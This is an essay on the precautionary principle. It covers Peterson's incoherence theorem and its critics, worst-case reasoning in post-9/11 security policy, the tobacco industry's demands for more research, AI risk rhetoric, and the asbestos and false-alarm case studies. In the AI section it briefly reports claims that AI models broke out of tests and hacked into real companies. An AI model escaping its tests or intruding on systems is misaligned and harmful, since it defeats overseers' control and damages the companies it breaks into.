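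Other defenders of the principle have made similar proposals. Ahteensuu suggests adding a clause under which a precaution must not plausibly impose an unacceptable risk of its own. He also reports that Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, recommended applying the principle to the precautions it prescribes. Peterson, who defended the principle in that paper, published his proof against it four years later. Marc Saner, whom Ahteensuu also discusses, would have regulators look for the point where a stricter precaution starts to do more harm than good.

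Under these proposals, regulators must investigate a remedy before they know whether the principle recommends it. This takes time, and much of the appeal of strong precaution was that governments could act early, without waiting for a full study. If slight evidence is enough to condemn an activity, it should also be enough to condemn the remedy, so a quick search may turn up a reason to reject almost any serious measure.

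The principle also cannot guide a decision when every remedy fails the test. If a country can choose only between nuclear power and coal, and each could plausibly cause a catastrophe, Steel's requirement rules out any version of the principle that would close the reactors and burn coal instead. This does not mean the country should keep the reactors. Officials would have to decide some other way, such as by estimating how many people each option would kill.

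Another problem is that people can pass the consistency test by defining the harm narrowly. A version that covers only radiation accidents can recommend replacing reactors with coal plants, which cannot melt down, while a version that covers only climate damage can recommend the reverse. Neither version forbids its own remedy, yet they give opposite advice. The test therefore works only if people first agree on which harms to count and include those on both sides. This is close to the wider view of risk that Sunstein asked for. Sachs's proposal to let companies argue that a product's benefits outweigh its risks moves strong precaution in the same direction.

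### Comparing the worst cases

Two options can both be dangerous without being equally dangerous. In the arsenic example, keeping the old limit leads, in the worst case, to 112 deaths a year. In the worst case for the new limit, the expense kills 28 people and the cleaner water saves only 5, a net loss of 23 lives. A regulator who compares these worst cases has a clear reason to choose the new limit. Similarly, someone could argue for cutting greenhouse gas emissions on the grounds that climate change could be far worse than anything the cuts might cause.

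Sunstein accepts that the principle can escape paralysis in this way. But he says that once it is amended to allow such comparisons, it is "much less distinctive" and looks increasingly like an attempt to weigh the health benefits of regulation against its harms to health.

A supporter could try to keep the principle distinctive by using maximin to choose, but this can give strange results. Suppose the official who sets the arsenic limit thinks a new limit will most likely save about 10 lives a year and lead to about 13 deaths. Maximin still favours the new limit, because the rule doesn't depend on what is most likely.

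Sunstein also warns that regulators who always responded to the worst case would spend too much on the dangers they understand least. For example, if a well-studied chemical kills between 90 and 110 people a year, and a poorly studied one probably kills 2 but might kill 200, a regulator who looked only at worst cases would deal with the poorly studied chemical first. It might be better to restrict the well-studied one and pay for research on the other. Manson's argument applies here too, because if the worst outcome of every option is the end of civilisation, the worst cases are equal and the regulator needs probabilities to choose between the options.

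Someone could avoid all these difficulties by applying the principle only to new technologies and not to the measures that restrict them. This rule is consistent. It would ban a new drug until the company had shown that it was safe, and it would not apply to the ban. But it leaves out the patients who die waiting for the drug. The strong principle gives no reason why a death that regulators could have prevented by approving a drug matters less than a death that the drug causes, so a defender would have to supply one.

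Ahteensuu concludes that the charge of incoherence defeats only implausible versions of the principle, and that critics who want to reject it altogether still bear the burden of proof. He is right that the repaired versions are not paralysing, but a regulator who uses one needs to know how plausible each danger is, how bad it would be and what the precaution would do. The paralysis argument therefore succeeds against any rule that lets slight evidence of one serious risk settle what to do, but not against rules that also require regulators to examine the precaution, which settle much less on their own.

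### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves that nobody can follow the principle and also meet a few requirements that he expects any reasonable person to accept. His proof does not rely on the side effects of precautions.

Peterson considers a person choosing between several acts, such as using a pesticide or not using it. She has no numerical probabilities, but she can judge that one outcome is more likely, or better, than another. He calls some outcomes "fatal", meaning bad enough for the principle to apply. His proof does not depend on exactly how bad that is.

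Because people disagree about how to word the principle, Peterson uses weak versions that he thinks all its supporters should accept. His more powerful theorem combines one of these with three other requirements.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the safer act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely |
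| Dominance | If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other |
| Total Order | Be able to rank all the acts, without preferring each of two acts to the other, and prefer A to C if you prefer A to B and B to C |
| Archimedean condition | If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this |

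The Archimedean condition is the least familiar of the four. To make it easier to follow, Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with probabilities, in a table adapted from Steel's book. The names of the outcomes below were added for this report.

| | Excellent (+10) | Good (+5) | Poor (−5) | Catastrophe (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

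The modified act is worse in that an excellent result is less likely and a merely good one more likely. But it is also less likely to end in catastrophe and more likely to end in a poor result, which is an improvement. These changes cancel out exactly, and both acts have an expected value of zero. Someone who accepts this trade-off considers the two acts equally good.

Precaution requires her to prefer the modified act, because its chance of catastrophe is 15 percent and the original's is 25 percent. She cannot both prefer it and regard the two acts as equally good. Peterson's proof also uses Dominance and Total Order, but this clash is central to it.

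If the catastrophe were scored at −1,000 instead of −10, cutting its probability by only about 0.05 percentage points would make up for the loss of excellent results. The Archimedean condition therefore lets a person give any finite weight, however large, to avoiding catastrophe. But a difference of 0.05 points might be too small to count as "sufficiently more likely", in which case Precaution would not apply and there would be no conflict. The theorem needs at least some cases in which the balancing change is large enough for Precaution to apply.

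Peterson also proves a simpler theorem about a stricter version of the principle, which adds that a person must regard two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two drugs each have a 1 percent chance of killing the patient, but one cures 90 percent of patients and the other cures 50 percent. Under the stricter version the drugs are equally good, while common sense favours the better cure. A supporter can avoid this theorem by dropping the added clause, since precaution does not require people to ignore every other difference between equally dangerous acts.

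### The dispute over the premises

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is logically valid but rejects three of the ideas behind it. He objects first that Peterson's premises compare the possible outcomes of each act, so the person choosing must be able to list them. The principle's supporters often want to use it when nobody can list the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem mentions mad cow disease, which turned out to cause a fatal brain disease in people, and oil spills where scientists cannot agree on how fish are affected. He argues that the theorem, even if sound, would not cover these cases.

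In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) answered that his theorem assumes nothing about what the person knows. It requires only that someone could rank the outcomes, perhaps after learning more. Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. He largely conceded the point about likelihoods but maintained that some outcomes may be impossible to compare in value however much anyone learns.

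Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself says the intuition behind the principle is that "some outcomes are so bad that they ought to be avoided" even if the potential benefits are enormous. Under the Archimedean condition, benefits can always make up for a somewhat higher chance of such an outcome, so anyone who accepts the principle in Peterson's sense has already rejected the condition. Boyer-Kassem adds that the condition treats all outcomes as comparable, including money and human lives, or gains for one group and deaths in another. Cost–benefit analysts make such comparisons by putting everything in dollars, and many philosophers think this is wrong.

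According to the rejoinder, Peterson acknowledged that the idea behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that a supporter of the principle is only "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". He takes the theorem to show where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis, and holds that a person's choice between them depends on what she values.

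His remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary premise misrepresents the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two repair plans. The probabilities used here are invented for illustration. Under plan X, any of five devices might explode and kill the repair team, each with a 6 percent chance. Under plan Y, only one device might explode, with a 10 percent chance. If no two devices can explode together, X has a 30 percent chance of killing the team and Y has a 10 percent chance, so a cautious person would choose Y. But X's most likely fatal outcome has a probability of 6 percent, compared with 10 percent for Y's, so Peterson's premise favours X if that 4-point difference is large enough to count.

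The premise gives the right answer if the five explosions count as one event. Peterson replied that this description is better, and that other principles of decision theory also give different answers when people describe a problem differently. Boyer-Kassem answered that Peterson had not explained what makes one description better. Merging the five explosions seems natural because they have the same result, but a vaccine might cause heart failure in some people and kidney failure in others, and it is less clear whether to merge those. This is a fair criticism of Peterson's wording, but it is less damaging to the theorem, because a better premise that added up all the fatal outcomes could still conflict with the Archimedean condition.

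Steel had raised a different objection to that condition. In Peterson's setting, people can only rank outcomes by how likely and how good they are, so Steel doubts that they could ever identify a change that "precisely" offsets another. He sees "no non-arbitrary way" to do it. Boyer-Kassem sides with Steel but suggests Peterson could reply that the proof requires only that a balancing change exist. Even if nobody can find it now, a better-informed person might be able to find it on a finer scale.

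### A proof with fewer premises

The philosopher Rush Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), has since shown that much of this dispute concerns features the theorem does not need. He drops Dominance and Total Order, and he asks only which acts are acceptable, not whether one is better than another. A person can find two acts acceptable because they are equally good or because she has no way to compare them. Stewart can therefore include choices whose possible outcomes people cannot rank. One of his examples is whether slowing down AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

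Of the two remaining premises, the precautionary one makes an act unacceptable if another available act is sufficiently less likely to end in an equally bad catastrophe. The other, Stewart's replacement for the Archimedean condition, requires only that the more dangerous act be acceptable in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes. The premises conflict because the precautionary one never allows a person to choose the more dangerous act.

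Stewart's result answers Steel because it doesn't require precise offsets. It also avoids the problem of the leaking nuclear plant, because each act it considers has only one catastrophic outcome. His answer to Boyer-Kassem's main objection is weaker. He shows that a supporter of the principle can't avoid the contradiction just by saying that some values can't be compared. But she can still avoid it by denying that a greater chance of catastrophe is ever acceptable.

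This position is consistent but hard to accept. Suppose an old dam has a 2 percent chance of collapsing and flooding a town. Draining the reservoir has a 1 percent chance of causing an equally deadly flood, and would leave the region's farmers without water for decades. If a difference of one percentage point is enough, the principle requires the town to drain the reservoir, however much the farmers lose. Some people will accept this because lives are at stake. Anyone who thinks the farmers' losses could justify keeping the reservoir full has accepted the kind of trade that the principle forbids.

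Peterson's theorem is therefore useful for finding out what a supporter of precaution believes. It doesn't show that the principle contradicts itself, and the title of his article overstates what he proved. The theorem also leaves open whether people should refuse every such trade, which depends on how much safety is worth compared with other things.

Stewart also considers using both kinds of reasoning in order. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed first keeping every option that has the best expected outcome on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. If more than one option remains, the decision-maker chooses between them using a second rule, which could be a cautious one.

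Suppose a reactor is worth keeping only if its chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in 500. If reasonable estimates run from one in 1,000 to one in 100, keeping the reactor is best on some estimates and closing it is best on others, so the government can err on the side of caution and close it. If every reasonable estimate is below one in 500, closing the reactor is never best, so it stays open. This procedure avoids the contradiction because it no longer puts caution ahead of every benefit. But it also means a government can't restrict an activity on slight evidence of serious harm alone.

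## How worst-case rules are abused

If every option carries some risk of catastrophe, a strict worst-case rule should leave officials unable to act. In practice, they pick the option they prefer and cite the rule against the others. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer and national security, calls this way of arguing "a cheap trick to justify what you already believe" in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He uses "worst-case thinking" to mean imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain.

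He makes four objections to it. It considers what might go wrong but not the benefits. It requires anyone who disagrees to prove that the nightmare is impossible. It can support either side of almost any question. For example, planes that fly near volcanic ash might crash, but if they stay on the ground, patients might die waiting for donor organs. It also makes ignorance persuasive, because the less people know about a danger, the more they can imagine. An honest but frightened official could make all these mistakes, but they are also useful to anyone who wants a particular result for other reasons.

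### Choosing the threat

Almost any threat can meet a one percent threshold. Suppose a hundred threats meet it and a government can afford a full response to three. The doctrine gives no way to choose among them, because it treats all hundred as certain. Whoever chooses the three can then say that the doctrine required action on each.

The Bush administration could choose which threats to act on under the one percent doctrine, and it invaded Iraq but left North Korea and Pakistan alone. A Washington Monthly blogger observed in 2006 that the administration had obviously not treated every one percent threat as a certainty. Following Suskind, the blogger took the doctrine to be mainly an excuse for ignoring unwanted analysis.

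According to a Commonweal review of Suskind's book, however, he seems to have relied almost exclusively on Tenet and others at the CIA, and there is no sign that he interviewed Bush or Cheney. His sources had a grievance, because the White House was ignoring their analysis. But the administration's selectivity is clear without their testimony, since its choice of wars is public.

Officials can also justify a budget with one threat and spend it on another. Mueller and Stewart (2011) point out in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that American officials were preoccupied with events like a nuclear explosion in Manhattan, while most homeland security spending went toward countering much smaller dangers, such as bombs set off by amateurs. Fear of a nuclear explosion made the whole budget hard to oppose.

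### Searches that find nothing

After September 11, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then the mayor of New York, later recalled that he and every other security expert had expected dozens of similar attacks over many years, but the attacks did not come. Spending on homeland security continued to rise even though the FBI, according to the political scientist Benjamin Friedman in *The Terrible "Ifs"* (2008), had grudgingly admitted by the end of 2007 that it saw no sign of jihadists in the United States trying to kill Americans.

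Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, liked to say that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Friedman replies that it is evidence of absence, though not proof. Likewise, in the earlier calculation about weapons inspections, each empty search should lower the estimate at least a little. If officials raise their estimate of a danger when they find something but don't lower it when they find nothing, the estimate can only go up.

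Supporters of the spending could answer that it stopped the attacks. That may be partly true, but officials can say the same of any precaution, so they need other evidence, such as plots the new measures uncovered.

A large response can also distort later analysis. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012) warns that once a government has spent billions on a precaution, analysts will tend to justify the expense, perhaps unconsciously. Its example is American missile defence, which had cost $35 billion and had failed 7 of 15 carefully controlled tests by 2011. A system that works half the time might still be worth having against a nuclear missile. The paper's stronger complaint is that the programme was exempt from the usual financial oversight, so nobody had to show that it was worth having.

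### The ban on hormone-treated beef

People with other aims, such as profit, can invoke a worst-case rule because safety is a more acceptable reason to give. Critics have often suspected such a motive behind the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe banned its own farmers from using the hormones in the 1980s and refused imports of treated meat. The United States and Canada, where many more farmers used them, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996.

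A WTO panel compared the ban with Europe's rules for pigs. Europe allowed no residues of hormones given to cattle to make them grow, but it set no limit on residues of carbadox, a drug that makes piglets grow faster and is a known carcinogen. The panel thought trade helped explain the difference, because Europe had a surplus of beef but not of pork. It also cited official European documents that mentioned the beef surplus and the interests of domestic producers.

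In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that Europe had not justified treating the two so differently, but it rejected the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The records showed that Europeans had been deeply anxious about cancer and scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. Europe also pointed out that its own farmers had to obey the ban.

Europe lost anyway. The Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle did not override the requirement for a risk assessment, and Europe had none that reasonably supported the ban. The requirement was not especially strict. According to a European summary of the ruling hosted by the University of Reading, governments may rely on a minority view from "qualified and respected scientists". When Europe kept the ban, the United States and Canada won permission to put 100 percent duties on European exports worth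 US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*.

The case is weak evidence that Europe was protecting its farmers, but it shows why requiring evidence of risk helps. Judges can rarely prove which of a legislator's mixed motives mattered. They can much more easily check whether anyone has assessed the risk. This requirement will also stop sincere legislators who have no evidence, which some supporters of strong precaution would consider unacceptable.

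### Powers that outlast the alarm

In November 2001 Bush authorised the military to detain and try foreigners suspected of terrorism. The first prisoners arrived at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, on 11 January 2002. CNN's *Guantanamo Bay Naval Station Fast Facts* (2026) reports that the administration claimed the US Constitution did not protect them because the base was not on American soil. The United States has held about 780 men and boys there and never charged most of them, according to Truthout's *Guantánamo Is a Linchpin*. Bounty hunters sold some of them to American forces for between $3,000 and $25,000, which gave the sellers an incentive to be careless about who they caught.

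The number of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay peaked at 684 in June 2003 and has since fallen to 15. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported in October 2026 that the prison stays open because Congress renews a ban every year on moving its prisoners to the United States. A 2019 estimate put the cost at more than $13 million a year per prisoner.

The Justice Department authorised "enhanced interrogation techniques", a euphemism for methods that included waterboarding. According to Commonweal's summary of Suskind's account, the methods became steadily harsher until the CIA felt free to threaten the two young children of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused planner of September 11. Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons in September 2006, and President Barack Obama banned the techniques in January 2009, but some of the programme's effects remain. Twelve of the 15 prisoners still at Guantánamo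 Bay came from the secret prisons, and the case against Mohammed has not gone to trial 25 years after the attacks.

The national emergency that Bush declared on 14 September 2001 is still in force. It ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every president has done so. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes President Donald Trump's reason in September 2026, that "the terrorist threat continues", which will probably be true every year. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked on the financial sanctions that accompanied the emergency, says that nobody decided to make them permanent, but that officials kept renewing them because letting them lapse was "unthinkable". Later presidents have extended the sanctions to Venezuela and fentanyl, which she says the people who first drafted them did not have in mind.

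Congress gave one of the surveillance powers an expiry date that eventually took effect. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, which also swept up messages from Americans in touch with them. In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days and then by 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House rejected a further extension on 11 June, by 218 votes to 198. The law lapsed for the first time the next day, as the privacy group EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

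The surveillance continued because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and the surveillance court had approved another year in March. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he still wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that internet companies would not refuse to cooperate (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

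Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, made a purely precautionary argument for renewal. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was "irresponsible to accept any risk" the government could control, and added, "We can make it zero". His argument counts only the risk of the lapse, which is the kind of half-calculation Schneier complains about, because renewal carries a risk too. The surveillance court's March ruling reportedly criticised search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals the law requires. By law the government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. Six weeks later it had published neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

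A power is open to abuse when officials can renew it by saying that some danger remains, without showing that the power reduces the danger or what other effects it has. A long-lasting power is not necessarily an abuse, because the danger may last too.

### Who gains from alarm

Friedman thinks bad politics explains American overreaction better than bad reasoning does. In environmental disputes, the public hears from both campaigners who warn of danger and businesses that warn of expense. In national security, he argues, nearly everyone with influence benefits from a sense of threat. The armed forces and their contractors need budgets, politicians want jobs for their districts, and neither party expects to win votes by telling people they are safe. Many independent experts rely on government grants or hope for government jobs.

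This can happen without anyone lying. An agency that exists to prevent terrorism will report on terrorism, and comparing terrorism with other dangers is someone else's job. Friedman's example is Alaska's homeland security office, which will never tell taxpayers that they would be safer if the state spent the money on snowploughs instead.

Mueller and Stewart tried to make the missing comparison. Their figures include the extra cost of domestic security in the decade after September 11, but not the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

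| Extra cost, 2001–2011 | Billions of 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | 360 |
| Federal intelligence | 110 |
| State and local government | 110 |
| Private companies | 110 |
| Terrorism insurance | 40 |
| Passengers' time lost to airport screening | 100 |
| Road deaths among people avoiding airport delays | 32 |
| Wider economic losses | 245 |
| Total | 1,107 |

They calculated that, to be worth the money, the extra measures would have to prevent or protect against 1,667 attacks a year that each did $100 million of damage, or more than four a day. If each attack did $1 billion of damage, the figure would be 167 a year. They say they chose assumptions that favoured the spending.

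The money could still be justified as a way to stop a much worse attack, if that attack was likely enough. Stern and Wiener's hypothetical attack, with 500,000 deaths, would be a loss of $3.25 trillion, and the extra costs in 2009 were $132 billion. By the formula for the threshold probability, measures that halved the risk of this attack and had no other benefits would be worthwhile only if the attack had a chance of more than about 8 percent a year. Someone might believe the chance was that high, but they would have to state that belief to defend the spending on these grounds.

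Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents and found no estimate of how likely an attack was beyond words like "high" and "persistent". To decide which sites to protect, the department often gave each up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A dam that nobody would ever attack could score 80, while a shop that was certain to be bombed might score 30. Multiplying the two scores would have given the dam zero. When government auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden its resources.

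Friedman concedes that governments can neglect threats as well as inflate them, especially dangers that no agency exists to fight, such as terrorism in the 1990s. His article also shows the risks of reassurance. He wrote that North Korea's nuclear programme was "slated for shutdown", but the country has since tested five more bombs.

### "More research is needed"

Schneier wants anyone who proposes a change to justify it over the status quo. This is a good rule for a proposed war, but it is much less suitable when the status quo is killing people.

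In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. "More research is needed" became their standard answer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but the companies kept disputing the link for decades. In 1969 an executive at one of them wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

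The companies exploited the demand for proof. They could always ask for stronger evidence, just as officials who exploit the worst case can always think of another catastrophe. Gaps in the research counted in the companies' favour, although they had the money to fill them. They presented a commercial aim as scientific caution. Meanwhile millions of people smoked, so the delay was at least as harmful as many false alarms. Friedman acknowledges that people who accuse cost-benefit analysis of serving corporate profits are partly right.

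Other industries adopted the tactic. Kayser-Bril reports that in litigation in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. The tobacco precedent doesn't show whether they were right, because more research is sometimes needed. A better test is whether people who ask for more research can say what result would change their minds.

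### Whether AI warnings serve AI companies

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, tells the tobacco story to argue that AI executives use the opposite strategy. He says they avoid regulation of the harm their products do now by warning that future products might wipe out civilisation.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events in 2023, when European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act and the public debate was about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In March, several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few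 months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that executives were both worried and competing. He has no evidence like the tobacco companies' meeting or memos, and he doubts that the executives made a secret agreement. Researchers had published similar warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies did not invent the idea, even if they benefit from it.

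Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. The Washington State broadcaster TVW quoted him in November 2026 as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people receive. Other sceptics fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. These are serious concerns, but LeCun is also naming a worst case, and he spent years at Meta, which has its own interest in how governments regulate AI.

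Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, said on TVW's programme *The Impact* that companies are trying to build systems far smarter than people and "we don't know how to do that safely". He cited a survey in which, by his account, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10 percent. TVW also mentions cases in which AI models broke out of tests and hacked into real companies. These cases are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but they are far less severe than extinction.

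Scher was describing the danger, not the companies' motives, but Kayser-Bril's explanation doesn't easily fit MIRI, which sells no AI models and warns against what the companies are trying to build. But MIRI depends on donors who share its fears, so Friedman's remarks about think tanks apply to it too. A warning can be true even when the speaker profits from it, so a speaker's interests are a reason to check the claim with people who don't share those interests.

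It also helps to look at what the speaker wants done and who would lose by it. A company that warns of catastrophe and recommends voluntary rules, or a licence that only large firms can afford, is asking for something it might want anyway. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the warning if the company asks for limits that would stop its own most profitable work.

### When the answer can be no

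Any rule about danger requires judgement. Even the threshold formula needs estimates of the probability, the loss and the side effects, and an official who wants a war can exaggerate the probability as easily as cite a doctrine. But others can check an estimate. When officials claimed to know that Iraq had weapons, inspectors and later inquiries could show that they were wrong. If the officials had said only that Iraq might have weapons, no discovery could have contradicted them.

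A rule is easy to abuse when the person relying on it never has to say what finding would make them stop. Under the literal one percent doctrine, no realistic finding would be enough, because nobody can rule out so small a chance. The cigarette companies, which were arguing against action, likewise never named a study that would satisfy them.

Somebody else must also be able to apply the test. Europe could not justify its beef ban under the trade rules just by believing in it, because judges it did not control could ask for the risk assessment. The supporters of Section 702 had to win a vote by a fixed date, and in June 2026 they lost. Both decisions may have been mistaken, since treaty judges can undervalue a real danger and legislators can let a useful power lapse. These checks make abuse harder, but they sometimes stop a precaution that people needed.

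## What false alarms and missed dangers have cost

The Iraq war was an expensive false alarm, but one war shows little about how often precaution goes wrong or how much damage its mistakes usually do. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, gathered broader evidence in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and the second had 20, according to IISD (2013). Every case in the first volume is a danger that was missed despite a warning.

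### A century of warnings about asbestos

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In their chapter *Asbestos* in the 2001 volume, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings from the first British report to the bans of the late 1990s.

| Years | What people learned | What British officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 1898–1906 | A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reports lung damage from the dust. A patient in London says he is the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. A French inspector reports about 50 deaths. | A government inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
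| 1911–1917 | Experiments on rats give "reasonable grounds for suspicion" | The Factory Department presses for ventilation, then finds too little evidence to do more |
| 1930–1931 | Among 363 workers, a quarter have the lung disease asbestosis, including 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more | Parliament's first dust regulations follow, but officials prosecute only twice by 1968 |
| 1955–1964 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers. Others link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure. | New dust limits in 1969 take no account of cancer |
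| 1998–1999 | | The government bans all asbestos |

The diseases take decades to appear, which made the delay easier to defend. Each time researchers documented the harm, factory owners could reply that the air had become cleaner since those workers were exposed. Researchers needed another 20 to 40 years to test whether the cleaner air was safe, and by then the air had become cleaner again, so owners could give the same reply.

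Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos cancers in the European Union over about 35 years. At €1 million a life, 400,000 deaths would be a loss of €400 billion. People are still dying from exposure that ended long ago. The Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) reports around 5,000 deaths a year. Mesothelioma accounted for 2,146 of them in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year in the 2010s.

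The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and the government expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of those cases and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but the long delay between exposure and disease makes one plausible.

The history of asbestos supports acting before proof is complete more strongly than it supports acting on slight evidence. By 1965 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so a ban then would have rested on good science. In 1898 the evidence was thin, and asbestos was useful for insulating boilers and protecting buildings from fire. The sensible response at that stage was cheap. Factories could have installed ventilation, and the government could have tracked workers' health over time,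 which Gee and Greenberg say was possible even then. Either step would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2013 volume acknowledges this gap, which a new chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, was meant to fill. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged regulatory false alarms, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation.

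They then applied a strict definition. Regulators had to have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national ones, and on journal articles where neither existed. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

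| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

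The four false alarms were all American. In one, the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that turned out not to matter in people. In another, regulators approved hardly any new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for about two decades from the late 1960s. In a third, the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, which returned in a much milder form.

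The fourth false alarm was the most harmful. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme that month after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The vaccination campaign cost more than $120 million, and lawsuits cost the government roughly another $100 million.

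One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, an idea that those at the meeting never properly discussed. Supporters of immediate vaccination had a serious reason, because in 1957 the flu had spread faster than doctors could distribute the vaccine. But stockpiling would have kept most of the protection while allowing officials to change their minds.

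Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them should not stop justified precautions. Their figures support only the narrower claim that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since the danger was real in at least 28 of the 88 examples that critics of precaution had gathered. Another 32 cases are unsettled and could include many more false alarms.

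Their definition also leaves out much of what critics complain about, because it depends on whether the danger existed and not on whether the response was worth it. Spending a fortune on a tiny but real risk would not count as a false alarm, and neither would a remedy that killed more people than the original danger. Most of Sunstein's examples are of these two kinds. A critic in Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* also objects that the definition excludes scares that did not lead to preventive action. Parents' fear of the MMR vaccine, for example, reduced vaccination in Britain, although every government kept recommending it.

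### Why nobody can simply count the errors

Ignored warnings that turn out to be wrong leave almost nothing to study, whereas disasters that follow an ignored warning leave victims, lawsuits and inquiries. Suppose governments ignore 1,000 early warnings from experts, and 50 of them turn out to be right. Decades later, historians can study 50 disasters, each preceded by an early warning. They could easily conclude that early warnings are nearly always right, even though 95 percent of these were wrong. The agency's case studies are good evidence of the damage delay can do, but they cannot show how often early warnings are right.

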